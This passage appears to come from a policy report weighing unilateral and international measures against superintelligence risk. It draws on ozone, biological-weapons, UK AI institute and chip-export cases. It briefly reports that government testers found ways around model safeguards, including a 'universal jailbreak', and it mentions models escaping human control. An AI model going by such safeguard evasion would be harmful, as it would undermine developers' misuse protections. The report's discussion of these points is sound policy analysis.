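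The argument therefore depends on how much better mutual restraint is, and the figure of 10 is only an illustration. Katzke and Futerman also give an example that points the other way. If the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, a government concerned only with national survival will go ahead. It would hold back only if its estimate for China fell below 10%.

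Rendall and colleagues doubt the political assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan assumes that China wouldn't start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that American leaders would want to use their lead to make AI safer. They note that the Trump administration aims for global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether artificial superintelligence would do what people want. This last objection seems the most damaging, because a lead improves safety only if leaders are willing to give some of it up. A government that won't slow down when it is comfortably ahead is unlikely to do so when a rival is catching up.

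A leading country can also use its advantage to do research and share the results. No government wants its rivals to lose control of ASI, so Rendall and colleagues expect other states to adopt a solution that works. For much the same reason, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Whether a one-sided moratorium helps China

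The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute cites the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence and over $53 billion of investment.

China may not be racing to ASI. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that it is. The US government has also allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which is odd if it believes it is in such a race. Alibaba's $53 billion plan is evidence that China is racing, but a company's ambitions aren't the same as a national programme, and the sum is less than a fifth of American private AI investment in 2025 alone (53 ÷ 285.9 =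 19%, own arithmetic).

Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the general technological lead that most American politicians want to keep. A moratorium on ASI alone would leave American companies free to sell medical software and coding tools, though it would still cost them something if a cautious regulator stopped them well short of ASI.

But the objection is partly right. In the worked example, the American pause raises China's chance of winning from 27% to 44%. The frontrunner still prefers to pause if C is above 0.70, because the pause also removes more than half of the risk of catastrophe. Anyone who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as extinction will put C below 0.70 and prefer to race. The pause is also much harder to justify if the two countries are level, or if it has no end date and the leader eventually uses up its whole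 lead.

### Making restraint believable

A rival is more likely to hold back if it believes that the first country's restraint will last. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make such a promise credible. They have a narrower promise in mind than a ban on ASI, namely that the United States wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They take four kinds of costly signal from research on international relations:

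| Kind of cost | When the country pays | AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying researchers to make AI systems reliably follow written rules about sovereignty | The country may want that research anyway |
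| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Keeping those researchers at work year after year | An aggressive country would also pay, to buy time |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | Putting AI chips in a foreign country that can seize them | The deposit may be too small |

Two problems affect all of these. A loss that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far more powerful. Intentions also change, so a promise from one president may mean little under the next.

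Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals, because they don't depend on anybody's good opinion. For example, the United States could put chips under another government's physical control and keep using them remotely, but lose them if it broke its promise. The deposit would have to be huge. If breaking the promise gave the United States a 50% chance of gaining $1 trillion, it would need to risk more than $500 billion of chips (own arithmetic from assumed figures). The United States might also be able to take the chips back by force.

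A country could try to make its promises impossible to break, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help attack other states. But developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and a rival would have to be sure the country had no secret system without the restriction. Still, a rival may not need complete certainty. It needs much less reassurance if it already doubts that ASI would give the United States overwhelming power, or that Washington would use that power.

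A promise not to build ASI may be easier to signal than the one Patell and Guest study. An aggressive government can fund safety research while it pursues ASI, but it can't stop training its most advanced systems without losing some of the lead it wants. It gives up more by stopping than a cautious government does, so stopping is evidence of caution. The signal works only if the rival can see that the training has stopped, so a country that pauses has good reason to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, even if no other country has offered to do the same.

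## Four cases in which a country acted first

The response multiplier is hard to estimate, and past cases are among the few sources of evidence about it. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, banned most aerosol sprays that damage the ozone layer in 1978, and restricted chip exports to China in 2022, each time before it had an agreement with the countries that mattered most. The United Kingdom acted on a much smaller budget in 2023, when it founded the first government institute for testing frontier AI.

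### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as aerosol propellants except for essential uses, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95%.

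The ban cost very little, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). Consumers had already cut their demand for aerosols by more than half after reading about the danger, and they could easily use roll-on deodorant instead.

Canada, Norway and Sweden introduced similar bans at about the same time, but the European Community adopted voluntary codes instead, partly because CFC producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries were influential. Europe then overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. By 1982 some American negotiators were saying that they wouldn't have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. When the United States asked the rest of the world to copy its ban in 1983, the talks made no progress for two years.

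So the American example failed to persuade most of the other big producers. Two later developments did more to persuade them. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and in 1986 the American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, backed international limits after progress on substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. It gave developing countries more time and, later, money, and it restricted trade with countries that did not join.

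The American government had meanwhile estimated what the cuts were worth to Americans. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), a White House memo, cited an estimate that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths. EPA also estimated what would happen if the United States alone carried out the Montreal Protocol. Scott Barrett, the economist who applied Hirshleifer's rules to countries, reports the results, and Sunstein reproduces them. Amounts are in 1985 dollars, and the ratios are this report's own calculations.

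| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373bn | $3,575bn |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21bn | $21bn |
| Net benefit | – | $1,352bn | $3,554bn |
| Benefit ÷ cost | – | 65 | 170 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone would have brought the United States 38% of the benefit of the full agreement (1,373 ÷ 3,575) at the same cost. It would have prevented 38% as much ozone loss as the agreement by 2050 (5.3 ÷ 13.8), but only 2% as much by 2100 (1 ÷ 48.8, own arithmetic). Acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage while other countries' emissions grew. The delay would still have been worth $1.4 trillion because so many Americans would have been alive during it.

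Delaying dangerous AI could likewise be valuable even if somebody builds it eventually. The comparison isn't exact, because ozone loss harms people gradually, so each year of delay protects them. If delaying AI only postpones extinction, people gain extra years of life, and any further benefit depends on using the time to make AI safer.

These estimates deserve some suspicion. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) includes the case of the United States acting alone "for comparison purposes only", because the Montreal Protocol already existed. Nearly all of the benefit is the money value assigned to avoided deaths from skin cancer, many of them far in the future. Benefits related to crops, fish, plastics, ports and cataracts total at most $62 billion in any version of the policy that EPA considered (own arithmetic).

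The discount rate therefore matters a lot. If EPA's rate was 2% and the typical benefit arrived 75 years later, a rate of 7% would shrink the benefit of acting alone to about $38 billion, still more than the $21 billion cost. If the typical benefit arrived after 100 years instead, the total at 7% would be $11 billion, less than the cost (own arithmetic, leaving the cost unchanged).

The cost estimate matters less. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the cost of eliminating CFCs at about $2 billion a year for the United States and $6.3 billion for the world. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, gave a much higher estimate, $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Both cover a full phase-out, so neither is directly comparable with EPA's $21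 billion for a 50% cut. But even $99.4 billion is about 7% of the benefit that EPA expected from acting alone.

With such a high ratio, a small country could also have gained by acting alone. A country with a tenth of America's population and a tenth of its CFC use would have prevented a tenth as much ozone loss for a tenth as many people, so it would have got a hundredth of America's benefit for a tenth of the cost, which is a benefit-cost ratio of 6.5. A country would have broken even at about 1/65 of America's size, or 3.7 million people in 1985, roughly the population of Ireland (own arithmetic, assuming equal incomes and equal sensitivity to the sun).

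How much credit the 1978 ban deserves for the Montreal Protocol is a matter of judgement. If other countries would have signed in 1987 anyway, the ban's response multiplier was about zero, or slightly negative if Europe did less because America had done more. Barrett's figures suggest an upper limit of +1.6 (own arithmetic). Other countries' participation added $2,202 billion to the $1,373 billion from acting alone, and the upper limit assumes that the first mover deserved credit for all of that addition.

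The American ban probably deserves a modest share of the credit for the CFC treaty, and it seems to have helped more by changing American companies' interests than by persuading Europeans. It gave those companies a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty. DuPont then had a commercial reason to want limits everywhere, because it could sell the substitutes abroad and didn't want competitors making CFCs in countries outside the agreement.

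### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. He allowed research to continue only for defence, and extended the policy to toxins three months later. By early 1973 the army had destroyed its stocks, which included anthrax and tularaemia, and the government had turned over part of Fort Detrick, its main biological weapons laboratory, to cancer research.

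The United States was giving up a serious capability. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe both superpowers as having advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. But the US government thought it didn't need them because it had nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "We'll never use the damn germs". Nixon intended to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons also act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the side that released them.

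Another, more calculating reason was that biological weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones, so a poor country could use them to threaten the United States. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that secret American trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale. Nixon's decision let him suggest to other countries that the weapons weren't worth having, which the article calls misleading. The decision also had some diplomatic benefit, because the United States was facing heavy criticism at the time for using herbicides in Vietnam.

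The United Kingdom had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union at first insisted that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or keeping these weapons, and more than 180 countries have joined. It has no routine inspections.

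The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the Americans were hiding their programme better.

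The Soviet programme existed before 1969 and expanded partly because Soviet scientists wanted to use the new methods of genetic engineering, so it would be unfair to blame Nixon for it. There is little reason to think it would have been smaller if the Americans had kept their weapons. Nixon's decision made it easier to agree on the convention, since the United States had already accepted the main obligation. The convention, in turn, probably discouraged some other countries from starting programmes. But the multiplier for the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, looks close to zero.

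The United States was probably still right to act alone. It lost little military strength, ended the risk of accidents in its own weapons programme and stopped drawing attention to a cheap way to kill millions of people. Global risk fell much less than it would have if the Soviet Union had stopped too, because a Soviet smallpox weapon could still have started a pandemic.

This case shows that a state can give up a dangerous weapon if it has another that serves the same purpose. It is weak support for a unilateral ban on ASI, because a government that expects ASI to bring a decisive military advantage won't think that its existing weapons are a substitute.

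### The United Kingdom's summit and AI institute

In 2023 the United Kingdom had no frontier developer of its own, although Google DeepMind was based in London. Its government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government also invited other governments and companies to a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

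The institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, later reported funding of £66 million a year, about £1 for each person in Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security and away from problems such as bias.

The institute costs so little that even a very small effect would justify funding it. At $1.33 to the pound, ten years of funding comes to about $880 million. British lives are worth $480 trillion on the method used earlier, so the institute has to cut existential risk by about 1.8 in a million to justify its cost (880 million ÷ 480 trillion). That is roughly 1/5,700 of the decade's AI risk on Ord's figures (own arithmetic).

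Access to models took longer than the announcements suggested. Several companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet done so. Later that year, the British and American institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The British institute got early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

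Two companies have described changes they made after the tests. In September 2025, OpenAI said that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these had led it to change its systems. Anthropic said that American and British testers had found ways around the safeguards on its models, including a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. Anthropic responded by restructuring part of its safeguards.

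This is better evidence than the number of models the institute has tested, because it connects the tests to changes developers made. But it comes from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative. The changes also concern misuse, so they don't show that testing would stop a company from releasing a model that might escape human control. Nobody knows how many of the weaknesses the companies would have found themselves.

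Other governments copied the idea quickly. The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit, and Japan and Singapore followed within seven months. South Korea and Canada opened theirs in November 2024, the same month an international network launched with ten members, including Kenya and the European Union. France and India announced institutes in early 2025.

The United Kingdom's example didn't cause all of these bodies to exist. The American institute fitted in with an executive order that President Biden had signed two days before the summit, and rapid progress in AI would have led some governments to start testing anyway. Suppose that ten foreign bodies each reduce risk by a tenth as much as the British one. The multiplier would be +1 if all ten exist because of Britain's example, and +0.3 if only three do (own arithmetic from assumed figures). Even +0.3 may be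 too high if the bodies test the same models and find the same problems.

The summit had less lasting influence than the institute. Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the next one in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Later summits focused much more on the economic benefits of AI. France hosted one in 2025, and Britain refused to sign its final statement. India hosted another in February 2026, called the "AI Impact Summit". Bletchley also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which has continued even as the summits' focus has changed.

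By late 2026, Britain's diplomatic lead had become mostly a technical one. In December 2025 Britain became the coordinator of the international network of institutes, which had replaced "safety" in its name with measurement and evaluation. It no longer controlled the summit agenda, and it still had no binding rules for powerful models. This is roughly what one would expect, since a host loses control of the agenda when the next host takes over, while experienced testers remain useful to developers.

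### Chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The chip restrictions could work quickly because Nvidia and its main competitors were American. The equipment restrictions depended on the Netherlands and Japan, which hadn't yet agreed to join.

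Japan and the Netherlands agreed in early 2023, but Japan's rules took effect only in July and the main Dutch ones in September. Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime, and they could still buy many older machines afterwards. Although the policy was meant to limit Chinese chipmaking, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Part of the increase came from old orders that ASML had been slow to fill.

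The controls have cost the United States a lot more than the aerosol ban did. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value when the government restricted sales to their Chinese customers. Their study covers controls on many technologies, and a fall in share prices isn't the same as a loss to the economy. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion in 2025 after the government began requiring licences for chips it had designed for China.

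China has also retaliated. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in 2025 it restricted rare earths. On 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. In November China suspended its broadest rare earth rules, and the United States suspended for a year a new rule extending its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A country that acts first by using a chokepoint can evidently face retaliation from a country that controls a different one.

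Chinese developers have found several ways to get computing power. Nvidia legally sold them the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower connections, until the United States restricted those in October 2023. One of these developers, DeepSeek, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and impressed engineers with how little computing power it needed. Smuggling supplied even more computing power. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's total, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, China has 50% more than it would without them (1/3 ÷ 2/3, own arithmetic).

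Replacing American chips with Chinese ones has been slower. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had made without EUV machines. Making AI chips in large numbers has been much harder, so Huawei's expected output for 2026 is still a tiny fraction of Nvidia's. But the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and in 2025 Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of some Nvidia chips that the US government allowed.

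American policy itself changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces limits on AI chip exports to most of the world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules |
| May 2025 | It scraps the January limits before they take effect |
| August 2025 | It allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
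| December 2025 | Trump says that Nvidia can sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | New rules allow officials to approve H200 exports case by case |

These reversals weaken the American case for asking allies to give up sales to China. A Dutch official could reasonably ask why ASML should lose Chinese customers for security reasons while Washington takes a share of Nvidia's revenue from China.

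The controls may have slowed China down. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The size of that lag doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because China might have lagged without them, and the lag also depends on how much Chinese developers learned from American models.

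China has acquired about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022. If it would have acquired 25% without the controls, and the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year, a rough estimate is that the controls set China back by about seven months (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5 = 0.57 years). The delay would be three months if China would have acquired only 15%, and ten months if it would have acquired 40% (own arithmetic from assumed figures). This estimate considers only compute, so DeepSeek's efficiency would make the delay shorter.

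Even if the 2022 controls slow China and achieve their aims, they could leave existential risk from AI unchanged or increase it. They were meant to stop China from using advanced chips for military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

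To see how, suppose that American developers account for 80% of the global risk and Chinese developers for 20%, and that the controls directly cut the Chinese part by a quarter, which is 5% of the total (own arithmetic from assumed figures):

| What developers do next | Effect of the reaction | Total cut in global risk | Response multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developers use their longer lead to become 5% safer | −4% | 9% | +0.8 |
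| Chinese developers cut corners to catch up and become 10% riskier | +1.5% | 3.5% | −0.3 |
| Chinese developers do the same, and American developers race too and become 5% riskier | +5.5% | −0.5% | −1.1 |

In the last row, the controls increase the risk even though they do exactly what Washington wanted. American behaviour matters more than Chinese behaviour in this example because the Americans are responsible for most of the danger. Someone who thinks a Chinese ASI would be far more dangerous than an American one would use different shares and might get the opposite result.

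The controls may be more useful for reducing existential risk later. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit frontier training, they would need to know where the advanced chips are, and licensing creates some of the necessary records. But smuggled chips don't appear in those records, and each chip that China makes for itself reduces America's leverage.

### Substitutes, self-interest and verification

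| Case | Was there a cheap substitute? | Was it worth acting alone? | Can anyone check what others do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, for aerosols at once and for many other uses later | Yes, by 65 to 1 on EPA's figures | Yes, by measuring the air |
| Biological weapons | Yes, nuclear weapons | Probably | Hardly at all |
| British AI testing | The UK didn't have to give anything up | Yes, if it cuts the risk by about 1.8 in a million | Partly, because other institutes publish some results |
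| Chip export controls | Not for lost sales to China | Disputed for security, unknown for existential risk | Easy for large machines, hard for chips |

A cheap substitute helped the ozone negotiations by reducing the cost of going first and giving DuPont a product to sell if others followed. AI safety research can do the same if it also makes AI systems more reliable. ASI itself has no obvious substitute, though narrower AI systems might provide many of the same medical and economic benefits.

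In the ozone case, it mattered even more that the first mover would gain whether or not others followed. The United States waited nine years between its aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol, and some of its officials came to regret the ban. A policy that is worthwhile only if others copy it may not survive that long. The British institute is less exposed to this risk because it can find a flaw in a model even if no other country has an institute.

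After other countries promise to join, verification makes the biggest difference to what happens next. In 2018 scientists noticed that the amount of one banned CFC in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have. A year later, another team traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, the Soviet Union hid a vast weapons programme for nearly two decades, and even a fatal leak didn't settle whether it was breaking the treaty.

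AI falls between the two, because a large data centre is much easier to find than to inspect. Before relying on anyone else's promise, a government planning to go first with a ban would therefore want to work out how inspectors could tell a training run for a medical model from one for ASI.

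## Comparing national and international action, worked for the United Kingdom

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. Governments do test models together, share a review of the science and talk about the risks. A ministry choosing between national and joint action is therefore comparing its own plans with these fairly modest efforts and with draft treaties.

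### What governments already do together

The network of national testing bodies has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members agreed in San Diego to concentrate on the science of measuring AI systems. The AI Security Institute reports that they met again in Seoul in 2026.

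The network's most concrete work is joint testing. Britain, Singapore and Japan led an exercise on AI agents, systems that can plan and use tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. These have more to do with misuse than with loss of control, but testers would need many of the same skills for both.

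The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common account of the evidence, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on its findings. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, more than 100 experts wrote it, with advice from a panel nominated by over thirty governments.

The United States and China have started separate talks on AI. They held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later they announced a regular dialogue, due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence"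 is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the White House's name for the talks doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over ASI.

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said before Trump's November trip to Shenzhen that the dialogue would cover good practice in testing advanced models, human control and warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

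Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

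An incident channel could be very useful if an AI system attacked computers in both countries and each government suspected the other. But it would help only after something had gone wrong, and neither government has to slow down any training run to set it up.

### What a treaty might contain

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and Barnett wrote it with two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they want the United States and China to lead a halt that could last for decades. Their draft sorts training runs by the number of computing operations:

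| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit, so nobody could train another like it, though people could go on using it.

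Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft also bans some research on algorithms, because a better algorithm would let developers build a more capable system without exceeding the limit. Members could impose sanctions on a country that refused to join, and disrupt its ASI project if necessary.

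Scher and colleagues think this would work technically if governments adopted it today, but accept that the political will doesn't exist. They also note that the halt would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, and that inspections could leak secrets.

Their estimates of delay are a good argument for joint action. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, about four times as long (24 ÷ 6, own arithmetic). These are rough guesses, and catching up with today's frontier isn't the same as building ASI.

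Other proposals are less detailed or would take more courage to carry out. Campaigners have called for "red lines" at the United Nations, which no AI system should be allowed to cross. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have published a plan for middle powers to force a halt. Leicht writes in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the plan relies on threatening to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. He praises its honesty about what such a halt would take, but can't see governments agreeing to it. He seems right, since any member of the coalition could gain a lot from a separate deal with Washington.

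### When national action helps joint action

Joint testing requires someone to employ testers, and a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would also require inspectors who can tell what a data centre is doing. Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting alone can't write binding treaties for frontier developers, but can build the machinery such treaties need.

Chatham House researchers argue that governments will manage meaningful global coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where there are existing institutions to build on. If they are right, a national institute is partly preparation for a time when governments suddenly want a treaty. Hiring and training testers takes years, so a country that waits for the crisis won't have them in time.

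National action can also give a country something to offer in negotiations. Britain has testers whom developers trust, and Cavanaugh and Singer argue that its promising AI and chip companies could give it something to trade with Washington and Beijing. Britain has to be careful about what it gives away in advance, for the reason Hoel identified.

National action replaces joint action when a country spends its money repeating work that others are doing anyway. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to let American agencies test their models for 30 days before release. If British testers run the same tests on the same models, much of their work will add nothing. They would do better to divide the tests with the Americans, which requires both countries to keep a competent institute.

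A national programme can also give a government an excuse not to contribute to an international one. A minister who has just paid for a British safety fund may tell foreign colleagues that Britain has done its share, even if a joint fund would have achieved more.

### Sharing the cost

Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that only a coalition should fund. It costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, that cut is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would lose $354 billion by paying for it alone.

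They don't say who would pay what. If the value of a life is proportional to income, each country's benefit is proportional to its GDP. The table divides the cost among the five countries in the same way (own arithmetic, rounded):

| | Benefit | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $646bn | $555bn | $91bn |
| China | $396bn | $340bn | $56bn |
| United Kingdom | $83bn | $72bn | $12bn |
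| Netherlands | $27bn | $23bn | $4bn |
| Singapore | $13bn | $11bn | $2bn |
| **Total** | **$1,165bn** | **$1,000bn** | **$165bn** |

All five countries gain, but Britain can do better by refusing to pay. The other four would still get benefits worth $1,082 billion, so they should go ahead without it, and Britain would get its $83 billion benefit without contributing. The United States and China can't do this, because the programme would collapse if either refused. The others' benefits would come to $769 billion without China and $519 billion without the United States.

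One remedy is a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if others join. Suppose each country promises the payment in the table, but nobody pays unless the promises add up to $1 trillion. Britain then has a reason to pay, because if it withdraws, the total falls short, the programme ends and Britain loses its $12 billion gain.

This works only if Britain believes the threat. The United States and China would together gain $42 billion by paying for everything themselves (646 + 396 − 1,000), so a British official might reasonably expect them to drop the condition and go ahead anyway, and would therefore refuse to pay.

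Environmental treaties use conditions of this kind. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of CFC use in 1986, had ratified it. Before the Copenhagen climate talks of 2009, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever happened, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It never moved to the higher target, which shows that conditions work only if other countries want what they would get by meeting them.

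For AI, the best condition depends on the measure. Research is useful even if no other country pays for any, so there is little point in making all of it conditional. A condition suits a ban on ASI much better. Parliament could pass a law that takes effect when the United States and China have both adopted a ban that inspectors can check. Until then, the law would not reduce the risk. It would also require no sacrifice from Britain, so Washington and Beijing would learn almost nothing from it about how seriously Britain takes the danger.

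### Whether Britain can lead

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants a ban without such a condition. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a RUSI guest commentary that gives his views rather than RUSI's, he proposes that Britain ban developing superintelligence on its soil and then build a coalition to ban it everywhere. He thinks Britain is well placed to do this because it held the first AI safety summit and founded the first government testing institute. He considers the testing institute insufficient because it only does research and tests models that developers volunteer.

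Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. But a government that expects its own developers to make the technology controllable won't think that description applies to what they are building. Browne's argument would be more persuasive after a frightening accident, or after research showing that control is much harder than developers claim. He also calls prohibition a "sure-shot way" to keep humans in control, which is true only if the ban covers everybody.

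Kamran Balayev, a legal and policy expert, makes a less ambitious case for British leadership. He accepts that Britain can't outspend the United States or China, but thinks it can influence how developers test and deploy powerful systems. He wants independent testing to become an international norm, and he wants Britain to coordinate allies that control parts of the supply chain, such as Dutch chipmaking equipment and Taiwanese factories. Chatham House likewise argues that past cyber crises show that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

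Leicht thinks most attempts to influence frontier developers from outside the United States and China are a mistake. He admits that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is a good way of implementing the law. But he expects that if a rule became a real burden, developers would get the American government to help them avoid it. He also doubts that the EU's rules add much to SB 53, a Californian law that already requires large developers to disclose safety information.

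He also argues that such rules can do harm. American politicians who dislike European regulation come to associate AI safety with it, which makes domestic safety laws harder to pass. Announcing that a treaty is meant to constrain the United States also makes the treaty less likely. Safety campaigners who ask a middle power to use its influence on the world's behalf lose the trust of ministers who want to know what their own country will gain.

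Leicht wants middle powers to strengthen their defences against misuse and prepare for the possibility that AI moves income from their workers to American companies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. According to Tom Reed's introduction to an interview with him, Leicht has also suggested that allied democracies build their own frontier models, for about $500 billion over four years. Leicht acknowledges that it would be hard to persuade finance ministries to borrow for this. Building these models might give middle powers more influence over AI, but it would also add another developer to the race to build frontier AI, so a ministry concerned with existential risk couldn't assume that it would reduce that risk.

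Leicht's argument is strong against laws that try to control foreign developers, but much weaker against testing and research. Britain got early access to Anthropic's Mythos models without threatening the company, because developers find British tests useful. No American president has had to defend a company because testers told it about a flaw in its product. Leicht's objection also weakens the case for a British ban more than the case for the institute, since a ban would need American support to have much effect, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports.

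### Three British options

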